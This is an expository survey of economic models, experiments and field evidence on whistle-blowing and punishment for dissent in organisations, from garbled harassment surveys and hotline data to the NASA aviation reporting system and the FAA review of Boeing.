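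Suppose first that the manager wants to meet a launch date and will install whatever the engineer produces. Under a ban, any fault comes to light once the buses are running, and the manager dismisses her for it. Hard work cuts her risk of dismissal from 50% to 10%, which is worth 4 to her, so she works hard. The mayor's expected gain is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. With protection, the engineer tells the mayor whenever the brakes are unsafe, and the mayor stops the installation. But the manager can no longer dismiss her, even for poor work, so she stops working hard. Only half of the designs are then safe, and the mayor's expected gain falls to 5.

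Now suppose the manager wants to keep the old brakes, because nobody will blame him for them. Under a ban, he rejects every design, so the engineer has no reason to work on one and the mayor gains nothing. With protection, the engineer can show the mayor that a design is safe without fearing the manager. Even if she doesn't work especially hard, half of her designs are safe and the mayor's expected gain is 5.

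| Manager | Cost of unsafe brakes | Mayor's gain with a ban | Mayor's gain with protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 20 | 7 | 5 |
| Approves everything | 100 | −1 | 5 |
| Rejects everything | 20 or 100 | 0 | 5 |

If the manager approves everything, the ban is better only if unsafe brakes cost less than 40, four times what safe brakes are worth. The case for the ban is weakest for the most dangerous projects. It also depends on how much the engineer slackens under protection. If 80% of her designs were still safe under protection, the ban would be better only if unsafe brakes cost less than 10.

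The case for the ban also depends on protection covering her poor work as well as her report. Suppose the agency could dismiss her for an unsafe design, whether or not she had reported it, but could not dismiss her for reporting. She would then work hard and have nothing to lose by warning the mayor. The mayor's expected gain would be 9, higher than under either of the other policies. An agency might find this rule hard to apply, since a manager who wants revenge can usually find something wrong with an employee's work. The agency should therefore have somebody else judge her work. A ban isn't the only way to keep her working hard.

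In this example, the engineer could have prevented the fault she reveals. If the manager had instead made the brakes unsafe by cancelling her tests, the threat of dismissal would do little to improve them. A ban would then deprive the mayor of the warning without producing better brakes.

In Ting's model, the politician may be better off if the employee can't speak, even though both want the same projects approved. Beim and colleagues reached a similar result for a whistle-blower who shares the higher court's views, but in their model the whistle-blower reports too often, whereas in Ting's the employee may work too little.

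Whistle-blowing can also weaken insiders' effort, because they may be bribed to keep quiet. In *Whistle-Blowing and Incentives in Firms*, a top manager plans to exaggerate the company's earnings, and the head of a division may have evidence of it. The division head is more likely to have that evidence if his own division has done badly. Since the top manager may bribe him to keep quiet, the division head can profit from a bad year and has less reason to prevent one. If shareholders could prevent such bribes, they could keep whistle-blowing without weakening his incentive to work.

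### Separate penalties for internal and public reports

A manager can also punish private and public dissent differently. *Public Disclosure, Private Revelation or Silence* (Austen-Smith and Feddersen, 2008) models a manager who announces a penalty for each action open to an employee who has seen a violation that harms society. She can say nothing, tell the manager or blow the whistle publicly. She and the manager each care to some degree about society as well as themselves.

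In the model, a manager may prefer not to know about a violation. Once the employee has told him, he must either pay to fix it or leave it and run a greater risk of exposure than if she had said nothing. The figures below are invented and assume a manager who cares only about what a violation costs the firm.

| | Minor violation | Moderate violation | Serious violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of fixing it | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
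| Expected cost if nobody tells him | 0.04 | 0.36 | 2.56 |
| Expected cost if he knows and does nothing | 0.1 | 0.9 | 6.4 |

The manager wants to hear about the serious violation, because fixing it is cheaper than the risk of somebody else exposing it. He therefore sets no penalty for reporting it to him, and the employee reports it. If she told him about the moderate violation, he would fix it, but he would rather not know, so he penalises her for mentioning it. She tells him only if she cares enough about society to accept the penalty. He wouldn't fix the minor violation even if he knew about it, so an employee who cares enough about it goes public instead of telling him.

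In this example, anybody who goes public reveals only the least serious violation. Austen-Smith and Feddersen find more generally that whistle-blowing may not become steadily more likely as violations become more serious. A regulator who assumed that employees go public only about the worst offences would misread the report. She would also hear nothing about the moderate violation if the employee kept quiet, even though that violation might do the public far more than 0.6 of harm.

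Employees often don't know how much their manager cares about fixing problems, but they can sometimes infer it from the penalties he sets. Austen-Smith and Feddersen give conditions under which managers who care more about society choose different penalties from those who care less. If an employee knows that only an uncaring manager would punish internal reports harshly, a harsh penalty discourages her both directly and by reducing her hope that he will fix anything. A manager who wants to keep complaints inside the firm therefore has reason to make internal reporting safe.

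### Subordinates who would have chosen differently

Employees can influence a leader without reporting anything. In *Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (2005 working paper, journal version 2009), Landier, Sraer and Thesmar use "dissent" to mean that a subordinate's preferences differ from the leader's. The leader has information and selects a project. The subordinate lacks that information but has to carry out the project, and may do so half-heartedly. They call this "passive resistance".

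Suppose a director must choose between two designs, A and B. She would gain 10 if A worked and 6 if B did. She has private evidence, which favours each design half the time. Neither design works unless the engineer makes a full effort. If he does, the design that the evidence favours has an 80% chance of working and the other has a 50% chance. The probability that he makes a full effort equals his estimate of the chosen design's chance of working, multiplied by 0.6 if he would have preferred the other design. These figures are also invented.

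If the director and the engineer both prefer A, she chooses A even when her evidence favours B, so he learns nothing about the evidence from her order. He gives A a 65% chance of working and makes the effort 65% of the time, so the project succeeds 42% of the time. If he prefers B, he will be reluctant to work on A, and the director does better to follow the evidence. He can then infer from an order to build A that the evidence supports it. Projects succeed 51% of the time, although he is less enthusiastic about half of them.

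In Landier, Sraer and Thesmar's model, some disagreement in the chain of command can prevent bad decisions and make the leader's orders more credible. An outside owner would also learn more from the director's choice of A if she knew that the engineer disliked it. However, her information comes from the director's decision, and the engineer has no evidence to give her, so the model doesn't show that spoken objections are reliable or that anyone should reward them.

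The result also depends on the director being unable to force the engineer to work hard. If she could make him always give full effort, she would choose A every time and ignore her evidence. Projects would still succeed 65% of the time, more often than with either engineer when he chooses his own effort. Obedience may therefore be more useful than resistance where a leader can easily see whether people are working.

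*Bottom-up Corporate Governance* (Landier, Sauvagnat and colleagues, 2013) provides some evidence from real companies. It counts top executives as independent if they joined the firm before the current chief executive was appointed. Firms with a smaller share of such executives were less profitable, and their shareholders earned lower returns after large acquisitions. These differences remained after controls for board independence and other standard measures of governance. This may be because independent-minded executives restrain the chief executive. But poor performance may also cause the lack of independent executives, if a failing company loses its old managers and hires a new team. The returns after acquisitions are harder to explain this way, because they concern particular decisions that the chief executive made.

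### Whose interest the penalty serves

These models give a stronger reason for discipline than avoiding embarrassment. Staff who can always appeal over their manager's head may work less hard for him, and a leader may struggle to carry out any decision if subordinates resist them all. Maravall similarly argues that governing parties need unity to act. An owner may therefore sensibly accept fewer warnings in exchange for better work. If she sets the penalty herself, she has reason not to set it too high, because she bears the loss when a warning fails to reach her.

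A manager who sets the penalty on the owner's behalf has different reasons from hers. In the example of the three violations, he discourages reports of the moderate one because silence saves him money, regardless of the harm to others. This doesn't make his staff work harder, but he could still tell the owner that a rule against complaints protects discipline, and she might find it hard to prove him wrong.

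A policy that suits the person at the top may not suit everyone who depends on the organisation. Levitt and Snyder describe police departments in which officers deal only with their direct superiors, face severe punishment for discovered problems, and almost never pass bad news upwards. They suggest that this may be efficient, because the police chief or the mayor may gain relatively little from knowing what is happening. Yet their opening example of a case where an early warning could have helped officials is the beating of Rodney King by Los Angeles police officers, which eventually led to riots. Residents whom the police might stop presumably value such a warning even more.

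Levitt and Snyder's result on pay implies that a principal who wants both hard work and early warnings should treat someone who admits that a project is failing no worse than someone who conceals the problem until the project fails. A manager who punishes the admission more severely can't justify this by the need to motivate people. Ting's argument might still justify banning staff from going over his head, but only if he uses his power over them to get better work out of them. To test a manager's explanation for a punishment, the owner should therefore compare what happened to employees who reported their own mistakes with what happened to those whose mistakes came out later.

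## Experiments on reporting under threat of punishment

The models differ on whether protecting insiders gives a principal better information or only more complaints. Experimenters can test this by making it safer for some people, chosen at random, to speak. Any systematic difference between what the two groups report must then come from the protection.

### Hiding real complaints among automatic ones

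Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, worked with a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh whose senior managers wanted to know how supervisors treated the staff. Outside working hours, interviewers phoned 2,245 workers from two plants and asked whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically hurt or sexually harassed them in the past year. About half the workers answered directly. For the rest, the researchers used *hard garbling*, in which the recording system kept every "yes" and also recorded a random fifth of all answers as "yes", whatever the worker had said.

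Suppose that 100 workers take part and ten of them say "yes". The system marks 20 answers as "yes" automatically. On average, two of these belong to workers who said "yes" anyway and 18 to workers who said "no", so the file contains 28. To recover the share who really said "yes", the researcher calculates

(share recorded as "yes" − 0.20) ÷ (1 − 0.20)

which is 0.08 ÷ 0.80, or 10%. A supervisor who got hold of the file would learn much less about any one worker, because only ten of the 28 recorded complaints are real.

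Garbling makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 workers, ten percent of whom say "yes", the random recording alone adds a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points if the system draws a separate lottery for each worker. Fixing the number of automatic complaints at exactly 200 reduces this to about 0.5 points. The Bangladeshi researchers' system similarly marked two answers in every ten, in an order based on team and sex. This gives workers a little less protection, since anyone who sees three complaints in a group of ten and knows that two are automatic can tell that at least one is real.

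The experiment tests Chassang and Padró i Miquel's claim that insiders report more when they can plausibly deny having done so. Every complaint is recorded as a "yes", and so is one denial in five. If the firm acted on every recorded "yes", it would therefore be five times as likely to act after a complaint as after a denial, a responsiveness ratio of 5. The table gives the estimated share of workers with each complaint. The first column estimates what the firm would have learned through its own channels, based on how many of the workers who complained to an interviewer said they had also used those channels.

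| Complaint | Firm's own channels | Asked directly | Garbled survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 3.7% | 8.7% | 13.5% |
| Physical harassment | 1.0% | 1.9% | 5.7% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.9% | 2.8% | 7.7% |

After allowing for differences between teams, Boudreau and colleagues estimate that garbling raised reports of threats by 4.5 percentage points, of physical harassment by 4.4 and of sexual harassment by 4.8, with standard errors between 1.1 and 1.5. They describe these as increases of 45%, 290% and 271%. The last two percentages are less precise than they look, because only six or seven of the roughly 400 workers in the control group reported each kind of harassment. Compared with everyone the interviewers asked directly, garbling roughly tripled reports of physical and sexual harassment.

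Nearly two in three workers who would report sexual harassment in a garbled survey deny it when an interviewer asks them directly. If the garbled answers are truthful, a direct "no" therefore lowers the estimated chance that a worker has been sexually harassed only from 7.7% to 5%.

The researchers also tried two other ways of reassuring workers. Interviewers first chatted with some workers about family and hobbies, and did not ask others for the name of their team or supervisor. Neither measure clearly increased reporting by itself. They may work better in combination with garbling, since reports of threats rose more when workers got all three than the separate effects would predict. A worker has to trust the interviewer before she will believe that the system garbles answers.

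### Did garbling work for the reason the theory gives?

Workers in the garbled group heard a longer script, which included an assurance that the system was "set up so that it's safe to report an issue". They may have responded to this assurance without thinking about the lottery. Boudreau and colleagues have some evidence against this. All the workers later answered another sensitive question directly, about supervisors who blocked requests for leave, and those in the garbled group were no more likely to complain. Most workers also seem to have understood the procedure. About 9% got at least one of two comprehension questions wrong, and when the researchers treat all of these workers as having answered "no", the three effects are still between 3.6 and 3.8 points. But the researchers concede that they can't fully separate the effect of the lottery from that of the assurance.

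False complaints are harder to rule out, since nobody has an independent record of whom the supervisors harassed. Garbling would also protect a worker who falsely accused a supervisor, and men might have more reason to do this because they get most of the supervisors' jobs. Garbling raised men's reports of threats by 12 points and women's by less than three. If men were making false complaints to win promotion, the effect should have been larger among workers with at least eight years of schooling, which factories informally require of a supervisor. It was not consistently larger among them, but this is a fairly weak test because fewer than one in five respondents were men.

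The stakes were also low because senior managers would see only totals, so a false complaint could do little harm to any particular supervisor. Chassang and Padró i Miquel recommend getting insiders to complain before increasing enforcement, and the experiment included only the first step. Malicious complaints might become more common if a firm began to base promotions on garbled complaints.

Boudreau and colleagues use the survey answers to examine whether victims could support one another's accounts. In teams where somebody reported sexual harassment, they estimate an 8% chance that somebody else did too. The figures for physical harassment and threats are 14% and 17%. They conclude that a rule requiring two complainants would miss most cases. However, these estimates are based on an average of seven workers per team, and the average team had 53. If 7.7% of a team that size had a complaint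 of sexual harassment, that would be about four workers, so a second victim may often exist even if she was not in the survey.

The same figures are relevant to Pei and Strulovici's model, in which an offender who fears being accused twice limits himself to one victim. If supervisors threatened workers at random, about a third of the teams with at least one threatened worker among the seven should have had a second. The estimated share is half that, which fits the model, but the calculation is rough and there were only 112 teams.

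*Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, December 2025) is a plan for a larger experiment that addresses several of these doubts. The researchers report that a community survey and a pilot had already reproduced the main effect. The design divides 5,377 workers at three to five factories between direct questions, garbling at 20% and garbling at 1%, with reassurances in the scripts kept as similar as possible. They scheduled the interviews for late December 2025 to February 2026.

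Garbling at the 1% rate gives a worker almost no statistical protection. If 7.7% of workers say "yes", about nine in ten of the recorded complaints will be real, compared with three in ten when the rate is 20%. If both rates increased reporting equally, workers would probably be responding to something other than the odds that a complaint is real. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that workers may value any deniability at all, perhaps because they expect that someone reading a leaked file would not know the rate.

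The plan also includes a test for false reports. Interviewers will ask whether an accident has killed anyone at the factory, and the researchers will compare the answers with newspaper articles. If garbling led workers to report deaths that never happened, some of the extra harassment complaints would be doubtful too. Workers who make such errors seem more likely to be confused than malicious, so accurate answers about deaths would not rule out that some workers lie about a supervisor they dislike.

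### Who controls the lottery

In Warner's method, known as *randomised response*, respondents run the lottery themselves, so a frightened one can ignore it and answer "no". If enough of them do so, a "yes" almost certainly comes from someone with a real complaint. People with real complaints then lose their protection and stop complaining too.

Chassang and Zehnder (2024), in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, argue that, in theory, randomised response is no better than a direct question, while hard garbling can improve on both. Their laboratory experiments confirm that hard garbling does better than direct questions. Randomised response also worked better than they expected, so some participants must have followed the instructions when it was not in their interest. Some participants made false accusations, but these had little effect.

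The surprising behaviour may not last in a real organisation. In the working-paper version, Chassang and Zehnder (2019) report additional experiments in which players could learn from data on how others had behaved. Their behaviour then moved to what the theory predicts. Employees who fill in the same survey every year, and talk about it afterwards, have many chances to learn this. A single survey of strangers may be different. Boudreau and colleagues note that randomised response could suit such a survey better, because respondents don't have to trust the organisers to run the lottery as promised.

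### Protection from dismissal

Garbling protects an insider by hiding what she said. Whistle-blower laws usually let the employer find out but forbid him to punish her, which creates a different temptation, to make false reports. Suppose the depot manager is about to dismiss a mechanic for slow work. If the law protects anyone who has reported a fault, the mechanic can keep her job by reporting one, even if it doesn't exist.

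In *Whistle-Blower Protection*, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2017) compare two kinds of protection in a laboratory experiment. "Belief-based" protection is easy to obtain, while "fact-based" protection sets a stricter standard. Belief-based protection led to more truthful reports but also more fraudulent ones, which weakened prosecutors' incentive to investigate and so made misbehaviour less risky. Fact-based protection reduced these problems.

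The depot owner under regime A likewise had no reason to act on a letter when a missed fault cost her 2. Protection leads Ting's employee to work less hard, while critics of these laws have in mind employees who respond to it by making things up.

The later version, *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020), is more pessimistic about protection and less certain about the reason. It again finds that protection leads to more reports of misbehaviour. The theory predicted that more misbehaviour would come to light and less would take place, but neither happened. The paper adds that unfounded claims and less informative reports were not the only cause. Stricter tests for who qualifies as a whistle-blower might therefore not restore all the predicted benefits. For a principal, the number of reports is a poor measure of whether a protection law works, since in this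 experiment it rose without those benefits.

Protection may also affect how managers treat their staff. In an experiment in Wallmeier's *The Hidden Costs of Whistleblower Protection* (2023), a manager can embezzle money from a third party. Her employee sees what she does and can trigger an investigation by reporting it. The two then play a trust game, in which both can gain by cooperating but each has to rely on the other. Wallmeier varies whether the employee has immunity and whether he is anonymous.

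The results suggest that protection could deter embezzlement but could also harm cooperation. Wallmeier and Promann (2025) published the study in the *Review of Law & Economics* under the same title. The deterrent effect is more encouraging than what Mechtenberg and colleagues found, which may be partly because Wallmeier's employee can trigger an investigation himself, without having to persuade a prosecutor made wary by false claims. Levitt and Snyder, and separately Ting, make a point about effort similar to the one about cooperation, that an arrangement which brings out bad news can make ordinary work go worse.

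### What a laboratory can't take away

Participants in these experiments risk some of the money they might have earned in an afternoon, whereas a real whistle-blower may lose her job, her references and her chance of working in the same trade again. A VoxDev article by the garment survey's researchers cites evidence that people who report violence by a colleague lose jobs and earnings for at least five years. Some of that loss may come from the violence itself, but no experimenter could ethically impose a comparable loss.

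Penalties in the laboratory are lighter than in a real workplace, and it isn't obvious in which direction this biases the results. A heavier penalty silences more people with true reports, so protection might bring out more true reports in a workplace than in a laboratory. But an employee who faces dismissal also has far more to gain from a false claim that would save her job. Laboratory participants also know exactly what they stand to lose, while an employee has to guess, perhaps from one story about somebody who complained ten years ago.

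The experiments are better evidence about the people who receive reports. A prosecutor who hears many false claims faces much the same problem whether the claimants are risking a salary or the price of a meal. The garment survey avoids part of the difficulty because its respondents had real jobs and supervisors. However, the researchers changed only how safe the workers felt, and the supervisors had no opportunity to respond with new threats, unlike the manager in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model.

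### Opinions that students keep to themselves

Students can punish classmates for what they say even without having authority over them. Braghieri (2024), in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, compares what college students say about sensitive political and social questions in private and in public. Because students are concerned about their image, they express different attitudes in public, and a listener learns less about what they think. Orlando, in *Political opinions under pressure*, an account published by Braghieri's university, puts this loss of information at 30% to 50% and says that the students were at universities in California.

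In a hypothetical example, half of the students on a campus support a policy and half oppose it, and supporting it is the respectable position. Everybody tells the truth in private, but 40% of the opponents claim in public to be supporters, so public support is 70%. Everyone who publicly opposes the policy means it, but only 71% of those who publicly support it do. A listener who takes people at their word will think that supporters outnumber opponents by more than two to one, while one who knows how often opponents misreport their views can work out that the campus is evenly divided.

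Both the strength of the pressure and listeners' understanding of it therefore matter. In an earlier version, Braghieri (2021) reports that the audience worsens the loss of information, so real listeners may not adjust enough for the pressure.

Braghieri's result supports the general idea behind Prendergast's model, in which yes-men also shade what they say towards what the listener wants, though they do it for money. The comparison with whistle-blowing is looser. Unlike a mechanic who conceals something about her manager by keeping quiet about brakes, a student who hides an opinion conceals something about herself. Students also risk only mild disapproval by speaking, which is little compared with dismissal. That such disapproval has a measurable effect suggests that a firm could lose a good deal of information without threatening anyone.

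### Voters who like rebels

Maravall's surveys associated a divided party with fewer votes but could not show that the division was the cause. In *Legislator dissent as a valence signal*, Campbell, Cowley and colleagues asked British voters about individual legislators. *Valence* means a quality that voters want in a politician regardless of policy, such as honesty. They combined one observational survey with two conjoint experiments, in which respondents judge descriptions of politicians whose characteristics vary at random. Because of this randomization, if respondents in the experiments prefer rebels, it can't be because rebels happen to hold safer seats or belong to a more popular party.

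British voters strongly prefer legislators who dissent, and the preference depends little on circumstances. Campbell and colleagues' explanation is that voters see dissent as a sign of integrity. The main alternative is that voters like a rebel because he has moved closer to their own opinion. Wagner, Vivyan and Glinitzer (2019) set out to distinguish between these explanations.

These findings may be consistent with Maravall's surveys, because a voter can admire a legislator for standing up to his leaders and still doubt that a party full of such people could govern. The experiments measure the effect of dissent on the rebel and not on his party, which Maravall studies. Dissent could therefore make a legislator more popular while hurting his colleagues. Izzo's model depends on the harm to the party, which these experiments do not test.

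The preference for rebels also affects how much voters can learn from a rebellion. Suppose a legislator who defies the whips loses a promotion worth 3 to him. A serious objector values rebelling at 5 and an opportunist values it at 1, so only the serious objector rebels. If voters see dissent as a sign of integrity and reward every rebel with something worth another 3, the opportunist values rebelling at 4 and rebels too. Voters then can't use rebellion to distinguish the serious objector from the opportunist.

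In Britain, this reward may be smaller than the surveys imply. *Legislator dissent does not affect electoral outcomes* used British data to test whether rebellion matters at the polls, and reached the conclusion in its title. People may like the rebels a researcher describes but vote for a party without knowing how their own legislator behaved. If so, opportunists have little to gain from rebelling, and dissent could remain a fairly good sign of a legislator's conviction. But the survey experiments don't show that dissent informs anyone about a government's hidden conduct, because the rebels are invented and there is no government with anything to hide.

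## Reporting records and employee surveys

Employees who complain at work can lose more than participants in a laboratory experiment, and many organisations count their complaints. These counts omit faults that nobody reported. Suppose the owner of many van depots receives 30 true reports of dangerous brakes one year and 60 the next. The number of faults may have doubled from 100 to 200, with mechanics reporting 30% of them each year. Or there may have been 100 faults in both years, and the mechanics reported twice as many in the second because they were less afraid. Her records would be the same in both cases. This is a practical example of Chassang and Padró i Miquel's theorem that a complaint rate under one policy is consistent with any level of wrongdoing.

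### Hotline reports and later lawsuits

NAVEX Global runs hotlines on which employees report misconduct to their own firm. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million of these reports, made to more than 1,000 publicly traded US firms. Welch and Penman (2021), in *The Value & Storytelling of Compliance Data*, give the period as 2004 to 2017. Firms that received more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits.

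Stubben and Welch summarised an earlier version, which covered over 900 firms, in *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). The figures below are the differences they associate with a one-standard-deviation increase in a firm's hotline use.

| | Following year | Following three years |
|---|---|---|
| Pending lawsuits | 3.9% fewer | 6.9% fewer |
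| Total legal settlements | 8.9% lower | 20.4% lower |

Firms with more reports tended to face fewer lawsuits. If the number of reports depended mainly on the number of problems, those firms should have faced more. Firms therefore seem to differ more in how readily employees speak up, or managers listen, than in how much there is to report. A board that treats a large number of hotline reports as a sign of a bad company will often be wrong.

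This doesn't show that the hotline prevented lawsuits. The firms that used it most were also more profitable and, in a subsample of large companies, better governed, so they might have had less legal trouble anyway. Nobody varied the penalty for speaking, so low hotline use could reflect either fear or a poorly advertised phone number. NAVEX, which supplied the data, has a commercial interest in the conclusion that more reports are better.

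The content of the reports fits less well with the idea that people with strong evidence come forward openly and in full. Welch and Stubben (2020), in *Throw out your assumptions about whistleblowing*, find that second-hand reports are more credible on average than first-hand ones. They attribute this to differences in what people report. Someone with a broken thermostat reports it first-hand, while a suspicion that a colleague is embezzling usually rests on what somebody else saw. Reports with few details are also especially useful in avoiding lawsuits and fines. According to compliance officers, some employees first send a vague report to see who answers, then give the details once they have found someone they trust. An owner who investigated only detailed reports would miss the most cautious insiders.

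One result in slides by Welch and Penman supports sceptics of easy reporting. When a firm calls its reporting system a "help line", it receives more reports, but investigators substantiate a smaller share of them. The friendlier name may make speaking up feel less risky, or it may lead employees to use the line for questions and minor grievances.

### Who exposes fraud, and what it costs them

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at US companies with more than $750 million in assets. They drew the cases from securities class actions filed between 1996 and 2004, excluding suits that judges dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. For each case, they read about 800 news articles to find out whose actions first led to the alleged fraud's exposure. They credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* with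 exposing Enron, for example, although the press called the employee Sherron Watkins the whistle-blower.

In 152 cases, someone other than the firm's management or board exposed the fraud. Employees did so in 17% of them, more than any other group, compared with about 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator. But Dyck and colleagues also think that few frauds can happen without several employees knowing, so in most of these cases some employees probably knew and somebody else spoke first. Some of those employees may have secretly tipped off a journalist, which the researchers couldn't always detect.

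Of the 27 employees who exposed a fraud, 37% hid their identity. Among those whose names are known, 82% said that their employer had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties, which works out to 14 of 17 people. Dyck and colleagues warn that the employees who spoke up presumably expected it to be worthwhile, so those who stayed silent would probably have suffered more if they had spoken up.

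The sample is also biased in the opposite direction, because when a manager listens to a complaint and fixes the problem, no class action follows and the employee never enters the sample. Welch and Penman compare relying on court cases and news stories to looking for lost keys under a lamppost. The 82% is therefore a poor estimate of the risk to an employee who is deciding whether to report something. In 29% of the cases with a named employee, there was also a suit for wrongful dismissal, and Dyck and colleagues can't tell whether the firm dismissed the employee for complaining or the employee went public in revenge for the dismissal.

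The evidence on auditors has a better comparison group. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year. When somebody else exposed the fraud, 14% to 15% of auditors lost the client, and the rate among large companies generally was about 5%. Auditors were more likely to lose a client after any fraud, but much more likely when they had exposed it themselves.

Rewards seem to have led employees to report fraud when penalties would otherwise have kept them silent. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the US government can collect 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. Such claims are common in healthcare, where employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The share of class actions that were frivolous was lower in healthcare. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) conclude in a summary of their study that the government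 could offer similar rewards for exposing corporate fraud in general.

The healthcare comparison is limited evidence because the percentages imply only about 20 healthcare cases. They are also shares of the frauds that came to light, so employees' share would also be high if other watchdogs were worse at detecting fraud in healthcare. The frivolous suits in question are shareholders' class actions, not employees' tips. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) provides a closer test, using appeals-court decisions that raised the rewards under the False Claims Act. Whistle-blowers then filed more lawsuits, and the government joined a larger percentage of them. That percentage should have fallen if the extra money had mainly attracted people with weak claims.

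Unlike a lighter penalty, though, a reward pays out only if the claim succeeds. Someone with a worthless accusation therefore gains little from a larger reward but a good deal from protection against dismissal. Dyck and colleagues find no evidence that the whistle-blower protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 had any effect, but their data end two years later.

### When losing a job costs less

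Losing a job is one of the heaviest punishments for dissent, and unemployment benefits soften it without making any complaint more or less true. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) use large increases in these benefits to study employees' complaints to the regulator about safety at particular workplaces. When benefits rise, so do the numbers of complaints, violations and penalties. The effects are concentrated in firms with weaker employee relations, internal controls and monitoring, where the researchers think retaliation is more likely.

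A seminar abstract for *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing* estimates that a law that completely prevented whistle-blowers from losing their jobs would increase complaints by 36.9%. The estimate extrapolates from changes in benefits to total protection, and it leaves out reprisals short of dismissal, such as worse shifts.

More complaints could also mean that workplaces had become more dangerous, for instance if employers who had to help pay for the benefits saved money on safety. The researchers say they rule out an effect of benefits on underlying misconduct. If they are right, the extra complaints concern existing hazards that employees had kept quiet about. The concentration of these complaints in badly run firms fits this account, but such firms probably also have more hazards to complain about, so it isn't independent proof that employees had kept quiet out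 of fear.

The researchers take the extra violations and penalties as a sign that the additional tips have merit. That is strong evidence against the idea that retaliation silences only people with nothing to report, but weaker evidence on whether it makes the average complaint more believable. In the original depot example, an owner who ended the punishment would have heard about three times as many faults, even though each letter was less likely to be right.

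A regulator could test whether fear had been screening out weak complaints by comparing the share of complaints that inspectors confirm before and after benefits rise. If the share stays the same or goes up, punishment had been suppressing good complaints at least as heavily as weak ones. If the share falls, the regulator has to weigh the extra hazards found against the extra visits that find none, as the depot's owner did. For hazards that can kill people, the extra visits will often be worth making.

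Employees also stay silent for reasons other than fear of dismissal. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, note that many employees don't know about regulators' whistle-blowing programmes, or doubt that anyone will investigate a tip. Regulators increasingly issue press releases to address these problems. A press release about a successful case could make employees better informed, more confident that a tip will be investigated and less afraid, all at once, so a rise in tips afterwards wouldn't show which of these had changed.

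### Confidential reports from pilots and mechanics

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) protects people who file reports by sending the reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. According to Martin, several earlier reporting systems had failed before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which enforces aviation rules, asked NASA to receive and analyse the reports. The system opened on 15 April 1976. The FAA pays for it, and it is open to pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and ground staff. It has since collected over two million reports, according to NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*.

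The FAA's *Business Rules* bar the agency from using a report in any enforcement action, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. The reporting system excludes both, passing reports about accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board and reports about crimes to the FAA and the Department of Justice. According to Flying magazine, someone who files within ten days of an incident can also gain immunity from FAA enforcement for a minor violation. A pilot who has strayed from her assigned altitude therefore has a selfish reason to report her own mistake. Levitt and Snyder's model supports this kind of bargain.

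NASA's staff also remove the reporter's identity. According to doc.surf's *Aviation Safety Reporting System*, they detach the part of the form with the contact details, return it to the reporter and remove identifying information from the rest. The public database often lists airports as "ZZZ", a code that, according to AOPA's *Safety through confidentiality*, has become a joke among pilots. After 1.4 million reports, NASA stated in a technical record that the system had never revealed a reporter's identity and had issued over 6,000 safety alerts. Pilots still have to trust the staff who handle their reports, but decades without a breach give them some reason to.

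The system is good at finding hazards but bad at measuring how common they are. It excludes accidents, fewer than 20% of the reports enter the database, and people choose whether to file. The immunity affects that choice. If the FAA became stricter about altitude violations, more pilots would want protection, and reports of such violations would rise even if pilots were flying as before. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, an aviation reference article, warns against statistical claims based only on how often something appears in the reports. It adds that airlines' own flight-data programmes, which encourage crews to report to their employer, may change what those crews send to NASA.

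None of this matters much to someone who reads a report to learn about the problem it describes. If a single controller writes that two nearby radio beacons have confusingly similar names, the FAA can check the names on a chart without knowing how many other controllers kept quiet.

### Fear of reprisal at Boeing

An investigator can also ask employees directly whether they are afraid. After two fatal crashes, Congress ordered a study of Boeing in 2020 as part of a law reforming how the FAA certifies aircraft (Koenig 2024). The results appeared in February 2024 in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of company documents, analysed seven surveys by Boeing and two unions, and held over 250 interviews of at least an hour each with Boeing and FAA employees.

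The FAA's 2024 expert panel report on Boeing found a "disconnect" over safety culture between senior managers and the rest of the company. Managers who appraised employees, set their pay and disciplined them could also investigate safety reports from their own part of the organisation, which made some employees hesitate to report concerns. Boeing launched a confidential online channel, Speak Up, in 2019, but employees distrusted its anonymity and preferred to tell their managers. Concerns raised with managers did not consistently reach the company's safety system, and employees who filed reports did not always learn the outcome.

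The panel looked especially closely at employees who certify designs on the FAA's behalf and may therefore have to refuse something their employer wants. Boeing had reorganised their management to make interference harder. The panel judged this an improvement, but found that managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings used to decide whom to furlough. Some of these employees described changes in how their superiors treated them, or new assignments they hadn't asked for.

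These are accounts of what employees feared and what some said had happened to them, and they don't establish how managers at Boeing typically rate people who speak up. To find that out, someone would have to compare the later appraisals and pay of employees who raised concerns with those of similar colleagues who didn't. Dyck and colleagues did this for journalists, matching 17 who had exposed a fraud with 154 who held the same positions at the same publications. None of the 17 was demoted within a year, compared with 12% of the others. A company's personnel department has the records to make the same comparison for its engineers.

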